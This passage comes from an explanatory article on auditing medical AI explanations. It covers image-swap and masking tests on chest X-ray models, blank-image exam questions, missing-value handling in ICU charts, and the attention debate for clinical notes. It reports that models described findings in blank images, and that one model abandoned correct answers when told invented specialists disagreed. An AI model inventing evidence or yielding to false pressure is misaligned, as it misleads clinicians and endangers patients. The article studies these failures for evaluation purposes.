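| MedGemma-1.5-4B (January 2026) | film and question | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
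| Mistral-Small-4-119B (March 2026) | film and question | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (May 2024) | film and question | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (July 2025) | question only | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (January 2025) | question only | 40.7 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO (May 2024) | film only | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 59.5 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on Yes questions and the accuracy on No questions, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. RAD-DINO, the vision-only reference, is an image network that turns a film into 768 numbers. A separate regression for each finding then calculates a probability from those numbers. RAD-DINO can't answer the questions about report sentences, so its scores cover fewer questions.

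LLaVA-Med, a medical model from Microsoft, answers Yes to every question. It did receive the film, since its input was longer with the film than without it. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted copy of the model and didn't compare it with the original release, so a conversion fault may explain this. Because it always answers Yes, LLaVA-Med scored 100% on a separate set of 80 films that all show the finding, while the three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

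The text-only MedGemma's results show how much the choice of questions can inflate a model's score. It answers Yes to about 93% of the questions about findings, and scores 91.8% on the 452 where every finding is present, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, which is given the films. On the 1,400 mixed questions it scores 46.4%, less than a system that always answered No would score. On questions that need the film, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy is 10.4 points higher than MedGemma's.

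The difference between the last two columns is what Lotfinia and colleagues call the swap specificity premium:

premium = share changed by an opposite-label swap − share changed by a same-label swap

The premium is zero for any system that ignores the film, whatever its default answer. Mistral's answers do change, but about equally often under both swaps, and its premium of 1.4 points is indistinguishable from zero. The other three vision-language models and RAD-DINO have premiums between 22.7 and 41.8 points, so their answers follow the label. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from Stanford.

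These four systems that use the image still keep between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the film is swapped for one with the opposite label. Those answers are wrong for the new film, but a system can get a film wrong by misreading it as well as by ignoring it. RAD-DINO, which has only the film to go on, also keeps 40%, so these percentages don't show how often a system ignores the film.

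The averages also hide large differences between findings. Swapping in an image with the opposite label changed 67% to 92% of correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) in the four models that used the image. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), it changed only 2% to 6% of correct answers in three of those models.

A swap can't show which part of the film matters, because everything else about the patient changes too. The invented pneumonia model would pass this test easily, since most films without pneumonia come from site B and have no metal marker. When Lotfinia and colleagues included only the 680 questions where both replacement films had the same X-ray view as the original, the premiums ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from how the films were taken, though the smaller set also has a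 different mix of questions.

An image swap is hard to interpret unless we know the correct answer to the same question for the new image. Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with a similar-looking one that was paired with a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. However, the new image's answer may belong to a different question, so the original answer could still be right. Some pairs in the training pools, which they built the same way, have a similarity of 1.00, so the replacement may even be the same picture.

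The audit covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and developers have since released stronger ones. The swaps need only a model's answers, so an auditor could also run them on a commercial system.

### Hiding the finding, and where to put the control

To test reliance on a region, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box on the 452 marked films and counted how many correct answers changed. They call this the causal grounding rate. As a control, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, either in the corner farthest from the box or at a matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest.

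| System | Box hidden | Corner hidden | Matched position hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

The apparent effect of masking the box shrinks for every system when the control mask is moved from the corner to the matched position. MedGemma's margin falls from 28 points to 18. Qwen's falls from 8 to 4, and the 95% interval for that 4-point margin starts just above zero. A corner mask is too easy a comparison because corners often contain little but background or a shoulder, while the box usually covers part of the chest.

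The matched mask can err in the other direction. Fluid in the lungs (edema) usually affects both sides, so the mirrored rectangle may also cover disease. On films showing edema, the matched mask changed 33% to 58% of the three models' correct answers, compared with 12% to 27% for the corner mask. For diseases that affect both lungs, the fair margin is probably between the margins obtained with the two masks.

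### The most accurate system barely needs the box

RAD-DINO has the highest balanced accuracy of the eight, but hiding the marked finding changes only 27 of its 430 correct answers (6.3%). Its regressions were fitted partly on films from the test, but this doesn't seem to explain its accuracy. On the mixed questions, its balanced accuracy was lower on films used in the fitting (61.9%) than on new ones (66.9%).

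Signs of the disease left visible elsewhere explain little of the low figure. Some findings have several boxes, and the test hid only one at a time, but the rate was still only 7.4% on films with a single box. The boxes themselves are a bigger problem. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did.

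The radiologists' answers also suggest that much of the evidence remains visible after masking. When two of them read 100 of the marked films, hiding the box changed 38.4% of one reader's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The second reader's low rate does not show that they ignored the lungs. The comparison is imperfect because the readers saw masks only on films that showed the finding, and could have come to treat a black rectangle as a hint that the finding was present.

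RAD-DINO may instead use context, such as tubes, pacemakers or the type of film. Its 768 numbers summarize the whole film, and the network that Sourget and colleagues tested could still detect pneumonia better than chance with the lungs hidden. The swaps aren't evidence against this, because they change the context along with the patient.

The mask may also fail to remove all the evidence. Enlarged hearts are the clearest case, because both radiologists approved every heart box they checked. Hiding the heart changed one of RAD-DINO's 100 correct answers, compared with 48% of Gemma's. The size of the rectangle may reveal the diagnosis, as with the glaucoma masks.

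Finally, the test counts an effect only if the probability crosses the threshold between Yes and No. If hiding the box lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer is still Yes and the test records no effect, while a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 counts in full. RAD-DINO's average confidence on the original film was 68.7% for the answers that changed and 91.2% for those that didn't, as one would expect if many probabilities fell without crossing the threshold. The vision-language models show the same pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that high confidence doesn't indicate reliance on the marked region. That is a fair warning to users, but the threshold alone could produce this pattern.

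RAD-DINO's default answer makes this worse. It answered Yes to 84% of the cat photographs, whereas the three vision-language models answered No. If hiding evidence pushes each system toward its default, their Yes answers will flip and RAD-DINO's will mostly stay put, even if all four rely on the box equally. The 6.3% is therefore weak evidence that RAD-DINO ignores the finding, and a poor basis for ranking it against the others. Further tests could separate the possible reasons:

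| Possible reason | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Signs of the disease elsewhere | Hiding every affected area changes many more answers |
| Context | The answer stays Yes on a film edited to remove only the disease |
| A weak mask | A slightly larger rectangle, or a fill of healthy-looking tissue, changes many more answers |
| The yes-or-no threshold | Hiding the box lowers the probability much more than hiding an equal area, though the answer stays Yes |

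A tester could also show the system only the area inside the box. But if the system usually outputs Yes even for a picture of a cat, a Yes for the box would mean little unless the tester ran the same test on films that lack the finding.

### Blank images in an Italian medical exam

Exam questions add another difficulty, because they often describe the patient in enough detail to answer without the picture. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, selected 60 multiple-choice questions from the Italian state exam for doctors that they judged to require an image. They put them to four commercial models, first with the real image and then with a blank one:

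| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

With five options per question, guessing would score 20%. Felizzi and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the model most dependent on the image, but they also report that its score fell largely because it refused to answer. Refusing to answer without the image is sensible, but it is little evidence of how GPT-4o uses an image when it has one. The small drops of the other three models show that either most of these questions can be answered without the image or the models had seen them in training, a possibility the study didn't check. They don't show that the models would ignore an image that contradicted the text, which could be tested by swapping in such an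 image.

The explanations are more worrying, because all four models sometimes described findings in the blank image. In one case Gemini named the wrong type of brain scan and supported its answer with a bright signal that wasn't there. All four models now have successors, but the problem may persist. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the most capable models also answered questions about images that nobody had supplied.

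A doctor who suspects an invented finding might ask the model whether it is sure. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (October 2026), Felizzi, Causio and colleagues tested whether this helps. They used the same 60 questions and an unnamed commercial model, apparently one from the earlier study. After each answer, they either asked the model to reconsider or claimed that three specialists agreed on a different option.

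| Challenge | Answers changed, real image | Answers changed, blank image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three invented specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

How readily the model changed its answer under pressure didn't show whether it had been given the real image. When challenged with simple doubt, it kept its answer, if anything, slightly more often with a blank image, though the difference could be due to chance. When challenged with the invented specialists, it changed its answer almost every time, so any effect of the image would be hard to detect. A second model changed its answer much less often when challenged with the specialists, in 34.2% of cases with the real image and 36.8% with the blank.

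The experiment's main weakness is its questions. The model consistently answered 38 of the 60 correctly with or without the image, so it may have relied on the text both times, in which case there is no reason to expect its answers to be firmer with the image. Only four questions consistently needed the image, and on those the model abandoned its correct answer at the first challenge even when it had the image. That is discouraging, but four questions are too few to show whether relying on an image makes an answer firmer.

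The model described the image as blank or unusable on 35 of the 60 questions, but still answered 29 of those 35. On one question, it first noted that the electrocardiogram was empty, then described an irregular heartbeat in it after the first "Are you sure?", and two turns later wrote that the image did look empty. This warning is useful to a doctor even when an answer follows, but the model omitted it on the other 25 questions.

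### Testing a written explanation of an X-ray

A tester can check a description of an image by hiding the part it describes. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) did this for short written explanations of a chest X-ray classifier, such as a sentence that attributes a diagnosis to an opacity at the base of the left lung. The system writes a sentence for each diagnosis, and a second network turns the sentence back into an image. Training rewards sentences whose images produce internal features in the classifier similar to those the original X-ray produces. This is meant to make the text reflect what the classifier detected. Five example explanations per diagnosis keep the wording close to a radiologist's.

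The vision-language model CheXagent draws boxes around the area that a sentence in the explanation describes. The tester masks the boxed area and checks whether the classifier changes its decision. The decision changed for 91.5% of the explanations when the classifier was already trained, and for 95.7% when it was trained together with WeNLEX.

Those figures are much higher than the 6.3% for RAD-DINO, but the comparison system scored higher still, at 97.6%. It learns by imitating human explanations, which Rio-Torto and colleagues argue makes its text plausible but unfaithful. If they are right, the test gives the higher score to the less faithful system. The comparison system also used its own version of the classifier, and it may have scored higher simply because that classifier's decisions were easier to change.

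Another result suggests that scores on the masking test depend little on the content of the sentences. A version of WeNLEX that writes for patients scored 91.4%, almost the same as the medical version. However, CheXagent could recover the classifier's prediction from only 64% of the patient version's sentences, compared with 90% of the medical ones. Rio-Torto and colleagues suggest that the simpler sentences still give the location, which is all the masking test needs.

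Nearly every mask changed the decision, but the test lacked a control. The classifier is fairly weak, with an AUROC of about 0.65, and might change its decision whenever a large enough part of the chest is hidden. Masking random areas would show how often that happens. A stricter control would mask the area described in another patient's explanation for the same diagnosis, to test whether the explanation describes this patient's film or just where the disease usually appears.

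## Time series: when a missing measurement is itself information

A chest X-ray has a value at every pixel, but a patient's chart has many gaps. A monitor may record heart rate every few minutes, while nurses may draw blood for a lactate test only a few times a day. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIR-BENCH*, built a set of questions from 500 intensive-care stays. On a grid of times and variables, about 20% of the cells for vital signs and about 90% of those for lab tests were empty. Most networks need a number in every cell, so developers fill the gaps before training. The model's input therefore already contains replacement values when a tester begins masking.

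### From a chart to a grid

To prepare a chart, developers typically divide the stay into hourly bins and fill each empty bin by carrying forward the most recent earlier result. They then normalize each variable by subtracting the average over all patients and dividing by the standard deviation. Many also add a missingness indicator, a second row that is 1 where the value was measured and 0 where it was filled in.

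An invented patient has a lactate of 3.0 mmol/L in hour 1 and 6.0 in hour 4. If the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is also 2.0, the steps give:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 3.0 | – | – | 6.0 | – | – |
| Carried forward | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Normalized | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Indicator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

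Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model relies on the lactate of 6.0 mmol/L, and sets the normalized value in hour 4 to zero. That zero represents 2.0 mmol/L, the lactate of an average patient, rather than a missing value. The 6.0 also remains in hours 5 and 6, because the developer copied it forward before the masking. The model therefore receives a lactate that falls to 2.0 in hour 4 and rises to 6.0 in hour 5.

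Filling the hidden bin with the value from hour 3 doesn't remove the result, since its copies in hours 5 and 6 remain. The tester has to delete the result from the chart and repeat the preparation, which puts 3.0 in all six hours.

The choice matters a lot even for a very simple model. Suppose that

probability of shock = 0.20 + 0.20 × (normalized lactate in hour 6) + 0.10 if the indicator shows a lactate test in hours 4 to 6

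| What the tester does | Normalized lactate, hours 4–6 | Indicator, hour 4 | Prediction | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 1 | 0.70 | – |
| Sets hour 4 to zero | 0, 2.0, 2.0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Deletes the result before the carry-forward step | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Deletes the result and clears the indicator | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sets hours 4–6 to zero | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
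| Sets hours 4–6 to zero and clears the indicator | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The comprehensiveness of this one lactate result ranges from 0 to 0.50, depending on how the tester removes it. The 0 is wrong, because the tester hid nothing that the model uses. The other scores are all correct, but they measure the effects of slightly different changes to the input. Deleting the result and clearing the indicator gives the model the input it would have received if nobody had run the second test, which is probably what most people mean by removing the result.

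The sufficiency gap has the same problem. If the tester keeps the result and its indicator in hour 4 and sets every other hour to zero, the prediction is 0.30 and the gap is 0.40. If the tester keeps the same result but carries it forward, the prediction is 0.70 and there is no gap.

Variables with few missing values have a milder version of this problem. A heart rate measured at two o'clock is usually close to the values at one and three, so hiding a single hour changes little even if the model relies heavily on heart rate. Hiding a longer block is a fairer test. The random control should also hide blocks of that length, because hiding scattered hours leaves their neighbors visible and makes any block look important by comparison.

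### What ordering a test reveals

Doctors tend to test sicker patients more often. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia and whose illness had been graded on a standard scale. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had lab results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1.

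Gaps in a patient's measurements can be informative. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 common lab tests among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders (time of day, day of the week and frequency) predicted three-year survival more accurately than the test results did.

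These figures describe hospital records and don't show that any particular model uses the timing of measurements, although a model trained on such records could learn to. Whether it does matters to an auditor, because a hospital that started measuring lactate in everyone at six each morning would remove that information without any change in its patients. A heatmap won't help much, because it can highlight "lactate, hour 4" equally brightly whether the model relies on the value of 6.0 or on the fact that somebody was worried enough to check.

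Masking can separate the effect of a measured value from that of its missingness indicator if the tester masks them as separate units of evidence. In the invented model, deleting the value alone lowers the prediction by 0.30, clearing the indicator alone lowers it by 0.10, and doing both lowers it by 0.40. The effects won't add up so neatly in a real network.

Both kinds of masking also add information. Replacing the measurement with an average value and leaving the indicator at 1 describes a patient whose doctor suspected something and got a reassuring result. Clearing the indicator as well describes a patient nobody thought to test. Both kinds of patient are probably healthier than the ward average, so the prediction may fall because of what the mask implies, in addition to the general missingness bias that any mask can cause.

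Leaving out the indicator row doesn't solve this. After the carry-forward step, a lactate that stays at exactly 3.0 for eleven hours almost certainly means nobody repeated the test. More elaborate ways of filling in missing values may have the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a separate network trained to fill in missing lab values, and reports that the prediction model could still partly recover which values had been measured.

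### Evidence for and against

A chart usually contains evidence both for and against a prediction, and hiding the two together can make their effects cancel. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.60 risk of dying. High lactate adds 0.30, good urine output subtracts 0.30, and heart rate and temperature add 0.05 each. An attribution that ranks these by the size of their effect correctly puts lactate and urine output first. But hiding both leaves the prediction at 0.60, so comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction, is zero. A poor attribution that puts heart rate and temperature first scores 0.10.

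Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, propose adding up the changes instead:

cumulative prediction difference (CPD) = the sum, over the first K masking steps, of the absolute changes in all class probabilities

With two classes, every change counts twice because both probabilities move. The good ranking therefore scores 1.20 and the poor one 0.20. A low score is better on a companion measure that masks the lowest-ranked values first.

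One study tested 14 attribution methods on a network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of data on 32 variables. The data came from 22,988 stays in MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. Masked values were set to zero. In the table below, the CPD scores cover the first 50 values masked, and the other two columns use the top 20%.

| Method | CPD | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
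| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.234 | −0.084 |
| LIME | 0.071 | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.127 | −0.071 |

The paper proposes its own variant of Integrated Gradients, TIMING, which keeps random stretches of the series at their real values while moving the rest from zero to the actual reading. Extrmask and ContraLSP, recent methods that learn which values to mask, lead on comprehensiveness by a wide margin, but ContraLSP ranks last of 14 methods on CPD.

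A small experiment by Jang and colleagues shows how much of this depends on the sign of the attribution scores. They masked 10% of the values and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same. When they ranked the Integrated Gradients scores by absolute size, it stayed the same in 97.4% of cases. When they ranked the same scores with their signs kept, so that evidence for the prediction came first, the figure fell to 85.5%, which beat Extrmask's 93.0%.

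That is convincing evidence that earlier comparisons treated Integrated Gradients unfairly, but comprehensiveness is still useful. A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is high wants the evidence that raises it, and a tester can check that evidence by ranking values by their signed scores and measuring how far the predicted risk drops when the top ones are masked. CPD is better suited to finding which values move the output in either direction. However, Jang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate CPD by alternating positive and negative evidence, because swings back and forth in the output raise the score.

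The scores also depend on the replacement value here. When 10% of the values in the MIMIC-III data were replaced with zeros, TIMING had a CPD of 0.597, Integrated Gradients 0.549 and GradSHAP, another gradient method, 0.522. With averages instead of zeros, all three scores fell by more than half, to 0.250, 0.243 and 0.250 respectively, and TIMING no longer led GradSHAP.

### Six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV

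The broadest masking comparison on hospital records so far is a benchmark by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. It follows several smaller ones, including a 2024 benchmark of popular explanation methods by Brankovic and colleagues, subtitled "Untrustworthy but could be useful". According to Fan and colleagues, the 2024 benchmark covered several tasks but didn't compare the methods across combinations of task and model, and had no public code.

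The new benchmark uses MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. There are three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, the researchers trained three networks:

- StageNet, a recurrent network, which processes a record step by step
- a transformer
- StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer

That makes nine pairs of model and task. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with six methods and a random baseline, and scored each method by

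score = comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency gap)

Gradient-weighted attention, which weights a network's attention maps by their gradients, works only on the two networks with attention, so it has six pairs.

| Method | Beat random scores | Beat Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
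| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

(DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and GIM adjusts gradients for the way attention can compensate for a missing input.)

Fan and colleagues recommend gradient-weighted attention for models with attention layers and Integrated Gradients for those without, partly because of computing time. Explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME, while gradient-weighted attention is about 15 times as fast as Integrated Gradients. Unlike the attention weights that did badly in the ERASER tests on text, gradient-weighted attention also uses gradients.

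Counting wins within each pair is sensible because it avoids comparing raw scores from different models, but the counts don't show how large each win was. If gradient-weighted attention and Integrated Gradients were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time, so its lead is weak evidence that it is better. From the counts alone, LIME's results against random scores can't be distinguished from chance either. LIME also used only 200 altered copies of each patient record, which is very few for a long record with hundreds of codes and lab values.

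When comprehensiveness is negative, a worse sufficiency gap improves the combined score. For example, a method with a comprehensiveness of −0.02 scores −0.018 if its gap is 0.10 but −0.010 if its gap is 0.50. This could affect comparisons among the weakest methods, which are most likely to have negative values.

Two of the tasks also involve poor models. The transformer predicts length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 58% or 59% for the other two networks, and it is the only model on which gradient-weighted attention did less well. For DKA, all three models are more than 99% accurate because the condition is rare, but their F1 scores are between 0.06 and 0.17. Nearly all the explanations in that task must therefore explain why a patient won't develop DKA, which is not what a doctor would usually ask about.

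### The replacement value behind the ranking

Fan and colleagues don't state what replaced a hidden measurement. They released the benchmark in an open-source library and probably used the comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures that PyHealth (2025) had announced in November 2025, before the benchmark came out. By default, PyHealth sets hidden values to zero and averages each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the input. The benchmark may have used other settings, but the defaults are the best guess.

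Zero is a strange value to use for masking these data. PyHealth's preparation step for lab values in StageNet's format carries the last result forward, writes 0 if there is no earlier one, and doesn't normalize the values. If the benchmark used this step, masking changed a normal sodium of 140 to 0, a level no living patient has. The training data did contain zeros, but only before the first result, where they meant "not measured yet". The step fills every later gap with the last result, so a zero in the middle of a series would not have appeared in training.

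PyHealth's masking code changes the values but leaves the measurement times visible, so a masking test that uses it can't detect whether a model relies on when or how often doctors ordered lab tests. Agniel and colleagues found that this information often predicts survival better than the results do. PyHealth also selects the top-ranked values to hide separately within each type of input. In its DKA task, which uses diagnosis and procedure codes and ten lab tests, when set to hide 10% of the input it hides a tenth of the codes and a tenth of the lab values, even if the explanation correctly gives the lab values no weight.

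Three methods beat the random baseline on every pair they were tested on. That finding is fairly reliable for this kind of masking, because the baseline was presumably tested with the same mask. The order among the methods is less reliable, because replacing values with zero tends to favor Integrated Gradients when it also uses zero as its reference, as *Back to the Baseline* proved for linear models. That can't explain why gradient-weighted attention did well, since it has no reference value.

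Rerunning the benchmark with other fills would be a useful check, and the library offers two. One is the average over the other patients in the same batch. The other, according to the documentation, adds random noise to the value, but the code replaces the value with noise centered on zero, which for sodium would be hardly more realistic than zero itself. Neither option deletes a result before the carry-forward step, which would require masking the chart rather than the finished input.

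### Is the evidence useful, and can the model find it?

A language model can read a chart as a list of times, variables and values, so a tester can delete an entry without replacing it. Nie and colleagues use this approach in CLIR-Bench, which has 6,600 four-option multiple-choice questions. One type is about a patient's diastolic blood pressure at the moment when the systolic pressure was lowest. Each question comes with the chart entries that determine the answer, so a tester doesn't need a heatmap to decide which entries to hide.

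They run a model on the full chart, on the question alone, on the question with only the marked evidence, and on the chart without that evidence. From the four accuracies they calculate:

sufficiency = accuracy with only the evidence − accuracy with the question alone

necessity = accuracy with the full chart − accuracy with the evidence removed

Higher is better for both scores, so this "sufficiency" differs from the sufficiency gap, where lower is better. Together, the two scores can distinguish useless evidence from evidence that the model fails to find. Suppose a model gets 30% right from the question alone, 80% with only the evidence, 35% with the full chart and 33% with the evidence removed. The evidence is useful, with a sufficiency of 50 points, but the model can't find it in a long chart. If the model scored only 32% with only the evidence, either the evidence would be uninformative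 or the model couldn't interpret it.

Most model families scored low on both measures. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5 on questions asking for a summary of the patient's condition, where its accuracy rose substantially when it was given only the evidence and fell when the evidence was removed. Nie and colleagues conclude that models often fail to find and use informative evidence.

The models' overall accuracy makes low necessity hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 mini scored 50.2% and Kimi 2.6 scored 49.1%, but most of the others scored between 23% and 31%, and guessing would score 25%. Removing the evidence doesn't make a model that is guessing perform any worse, so low necessity may just mean that the model can't do the task. Even the better two had particular trouble with some questions. On the task of judging whether the chart contains enough measurements to support an answer, Kimi scored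 73% but GPT-5.4 mini scored only 45%. Developers have since released much stronger models.

In a further test, the researchers edited the evidence so that the correct answer changed. Models followed the change in fewer than 1.2% of cases. When the researchers edited irrelevant entries instead, three of the four model families kept their answers only about 25% of the time. Presumably both rates count only answers that are also correct, because otherwise the models would be ignoring relevant edits and reacting to irrelevant ones. Under that scoring, a model that always chose option B would score 0% on the first test and about 25% on the second, close to most of these models' results.

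Deleting entries from a chart can change a model's answer even when the evidence stays. When Nie and colleagues removed other measurements but kept the marked evidence, average accuracy hardly changed, but Qwen3.6 switched its answer in 32.2% of cases, and a group of models adapted from time-series forecasting did so in 54.6%. A tester who sees a different answer after removing the evidence should therefore also try deleting the same number of irrelevant entries instead, and count how many individual answers change each time.

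## Clinical notes and written reasons: when the same fact appears many times

Doctors often start a new note by copying the previous one, so a diagnosis recorded on Monday may still appear in Wednesday's note, along with the drug that treats it. Hiding one mention of the diagnosis therefore removes little of the evidence for it. The same problem arises when language models write reasons for their own answers, because a reason may cite only one of several clues that support the same answer.

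### Ways to hide words

Testers commonly hide text in one of four ways:

- Deleting a word closes the gap. The text stays readable but may now mean something else.
- A mask token is a marker that models such as BERT learned to fill in during their first round of training. It shows the model that a word is missing, and the model may work out which one from the context.
- An unknown-word token stands for any word outside the model's vocabulary. A model trained on notes full of rare drug names and typing errors has seen it before, but may have learned that it signals something unusual.
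- Removing a whole sentence leaves grammatical text but takes away every other fact in that sentence.

The size of the evidence unit matters at least as much. Suppose a record consists of three invented entries:

- Monday: "Fever and cough. X-ray shows pneumonia but no pneumothorax, ceftriaxone started."
- Tuesday: "Pneumonia, on ceftriaxone. Less breathless."
- Wednesday: "Pneumonia, on ceftriaxone. Walking in the corridor."

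A model gives the diagnosis code for pneumonia a probability of 0.90 if the word "pneumonia" appears anywhere, 0.60 if only the antibiotic ceftriaxone appears, and 0.10 if neither does.

| What the tester hides | Prediction | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pneumonia" on Monday | 0.90 | 0 |
| Monday's whole entry | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Pneumonia" in all three entries | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Every sentence that mentions pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.80 |

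An explanation that highlights Monday's "pneumonia" scores 0, even though the model uses that word. The 0.80 in the last row is too high, because all those sentences also mention ceftriaxone. Hiding every mention of the concept comes closest to what a doctor would want to know, but the tester needs a list of synonyms and abbreviations, and any missing from the list stay in the text. A fair random control must then hide every mention of another concept that appears about as often. For example, hiding all three mentions of ceftriaxone leaves the prediction at 0.90.

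Negation causes a different problem. Suppose a second model estimates the probability of a pneumothorax. It returns 0.05 for this record, which says "no pneumothorax", 0.10 for a record that doesn't mention the condition, and 0.85 for one that reports it. Deleting "no pneumothorax" raises the prediction by 0.05, but deleting only "no" raises it by 0.80, because the note now reports a pneumothorax. The larger change shows that the negation affects the prediction. It doesn't show that the low prediction depended heavily on the phrase, since the prediction is nearly as low without it. Replacing "no" with a mask token makes the note ambiguous, because the missing word could also be "large". Masking a finding and its negation as one unit avoids these problems.

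### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a well-known argument about explanations of text models. Jain and Wallace trained networks with attention on a range of text datasets, two of which consisted of discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, averaging about 2,000 words each. They trained one network to identify patients with a diabetes code and another to distinguish chronic from acute anemia.

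In one experiment, Jain and Wallace removed each word in turn and compared the change in the prediction with the word's attention weight. The average Kendall coefficient on the hospital tasks was between 0.38 and 0.44, a modest agreement. Gradients generally agreed with single-word removal better than attention did, which they take as a sign that attention's weak agreement isn't just noise. But gradients and single-word removal both measure the effect of one word at a time. If a summary mentions diabetes six times, both may give every mention a low score, while the attention weights could be high on all six. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from repetition in the notes.

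In another experiment, they changed the attention weights inside the trained network but not the words. They either shuffled the weights or searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. They often found very different weights that met this limit, and argued that a heatmap of the original weights is misleading if very different weights give the same prediction. Patients whom the network predicted to have diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, probably because a few words in the summary almost always mean diabetes.

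Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections. First, the parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so weights inserted by hand don't show what any real network would do. Second, finding another explanation doesn't refute the first, because attention offers one possible explanation, not the only one. The invented record illustrates the second objection, since a heatmap that highlights Monday's "pneumonia" and one that highlights Tuesday's both show enough evidence for the prediction.

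They also tested whether the weights matter. When they forced the attention to be equal on all words, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia, so attention did contribute something on the hospital tasks. They then gave various weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anemia |
| --- | --- | --- |
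| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| The original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| A network trained to predict the same but attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights were much more useful than the alternative ones, which suggests that they pick out informative words. For anemia, the alternative weights worked just as well, as one would expect if the summaries contain several sets of words that are each enough to identify the type of anemia. No single heatmap can therefore be taken to show the only evidence.

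Neither experiment on the attention weights measures the comprehensiveness of the most-attended words. DeYoung and colleagues measured it on other kinds of text, where the most-attended words scored only slightly higher than random words.

### Evidence for diagnosis codes

Hospitals assign standard diagnosis codes to each stay, mainly for billing and statistics. A model that suggests codes from a discharge summary may return a dozen, and each needs its own explanation. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) examines explanations produced by AttInGrad, a method that multiplies each word's attention weight by a gradient-based score. The paper uses AttInGrad because it did better on both faithfulness and plausibility than other gradient-based and perturbation-based methods in a 2024 comparison by Edin and others, separate from their work on normalization.

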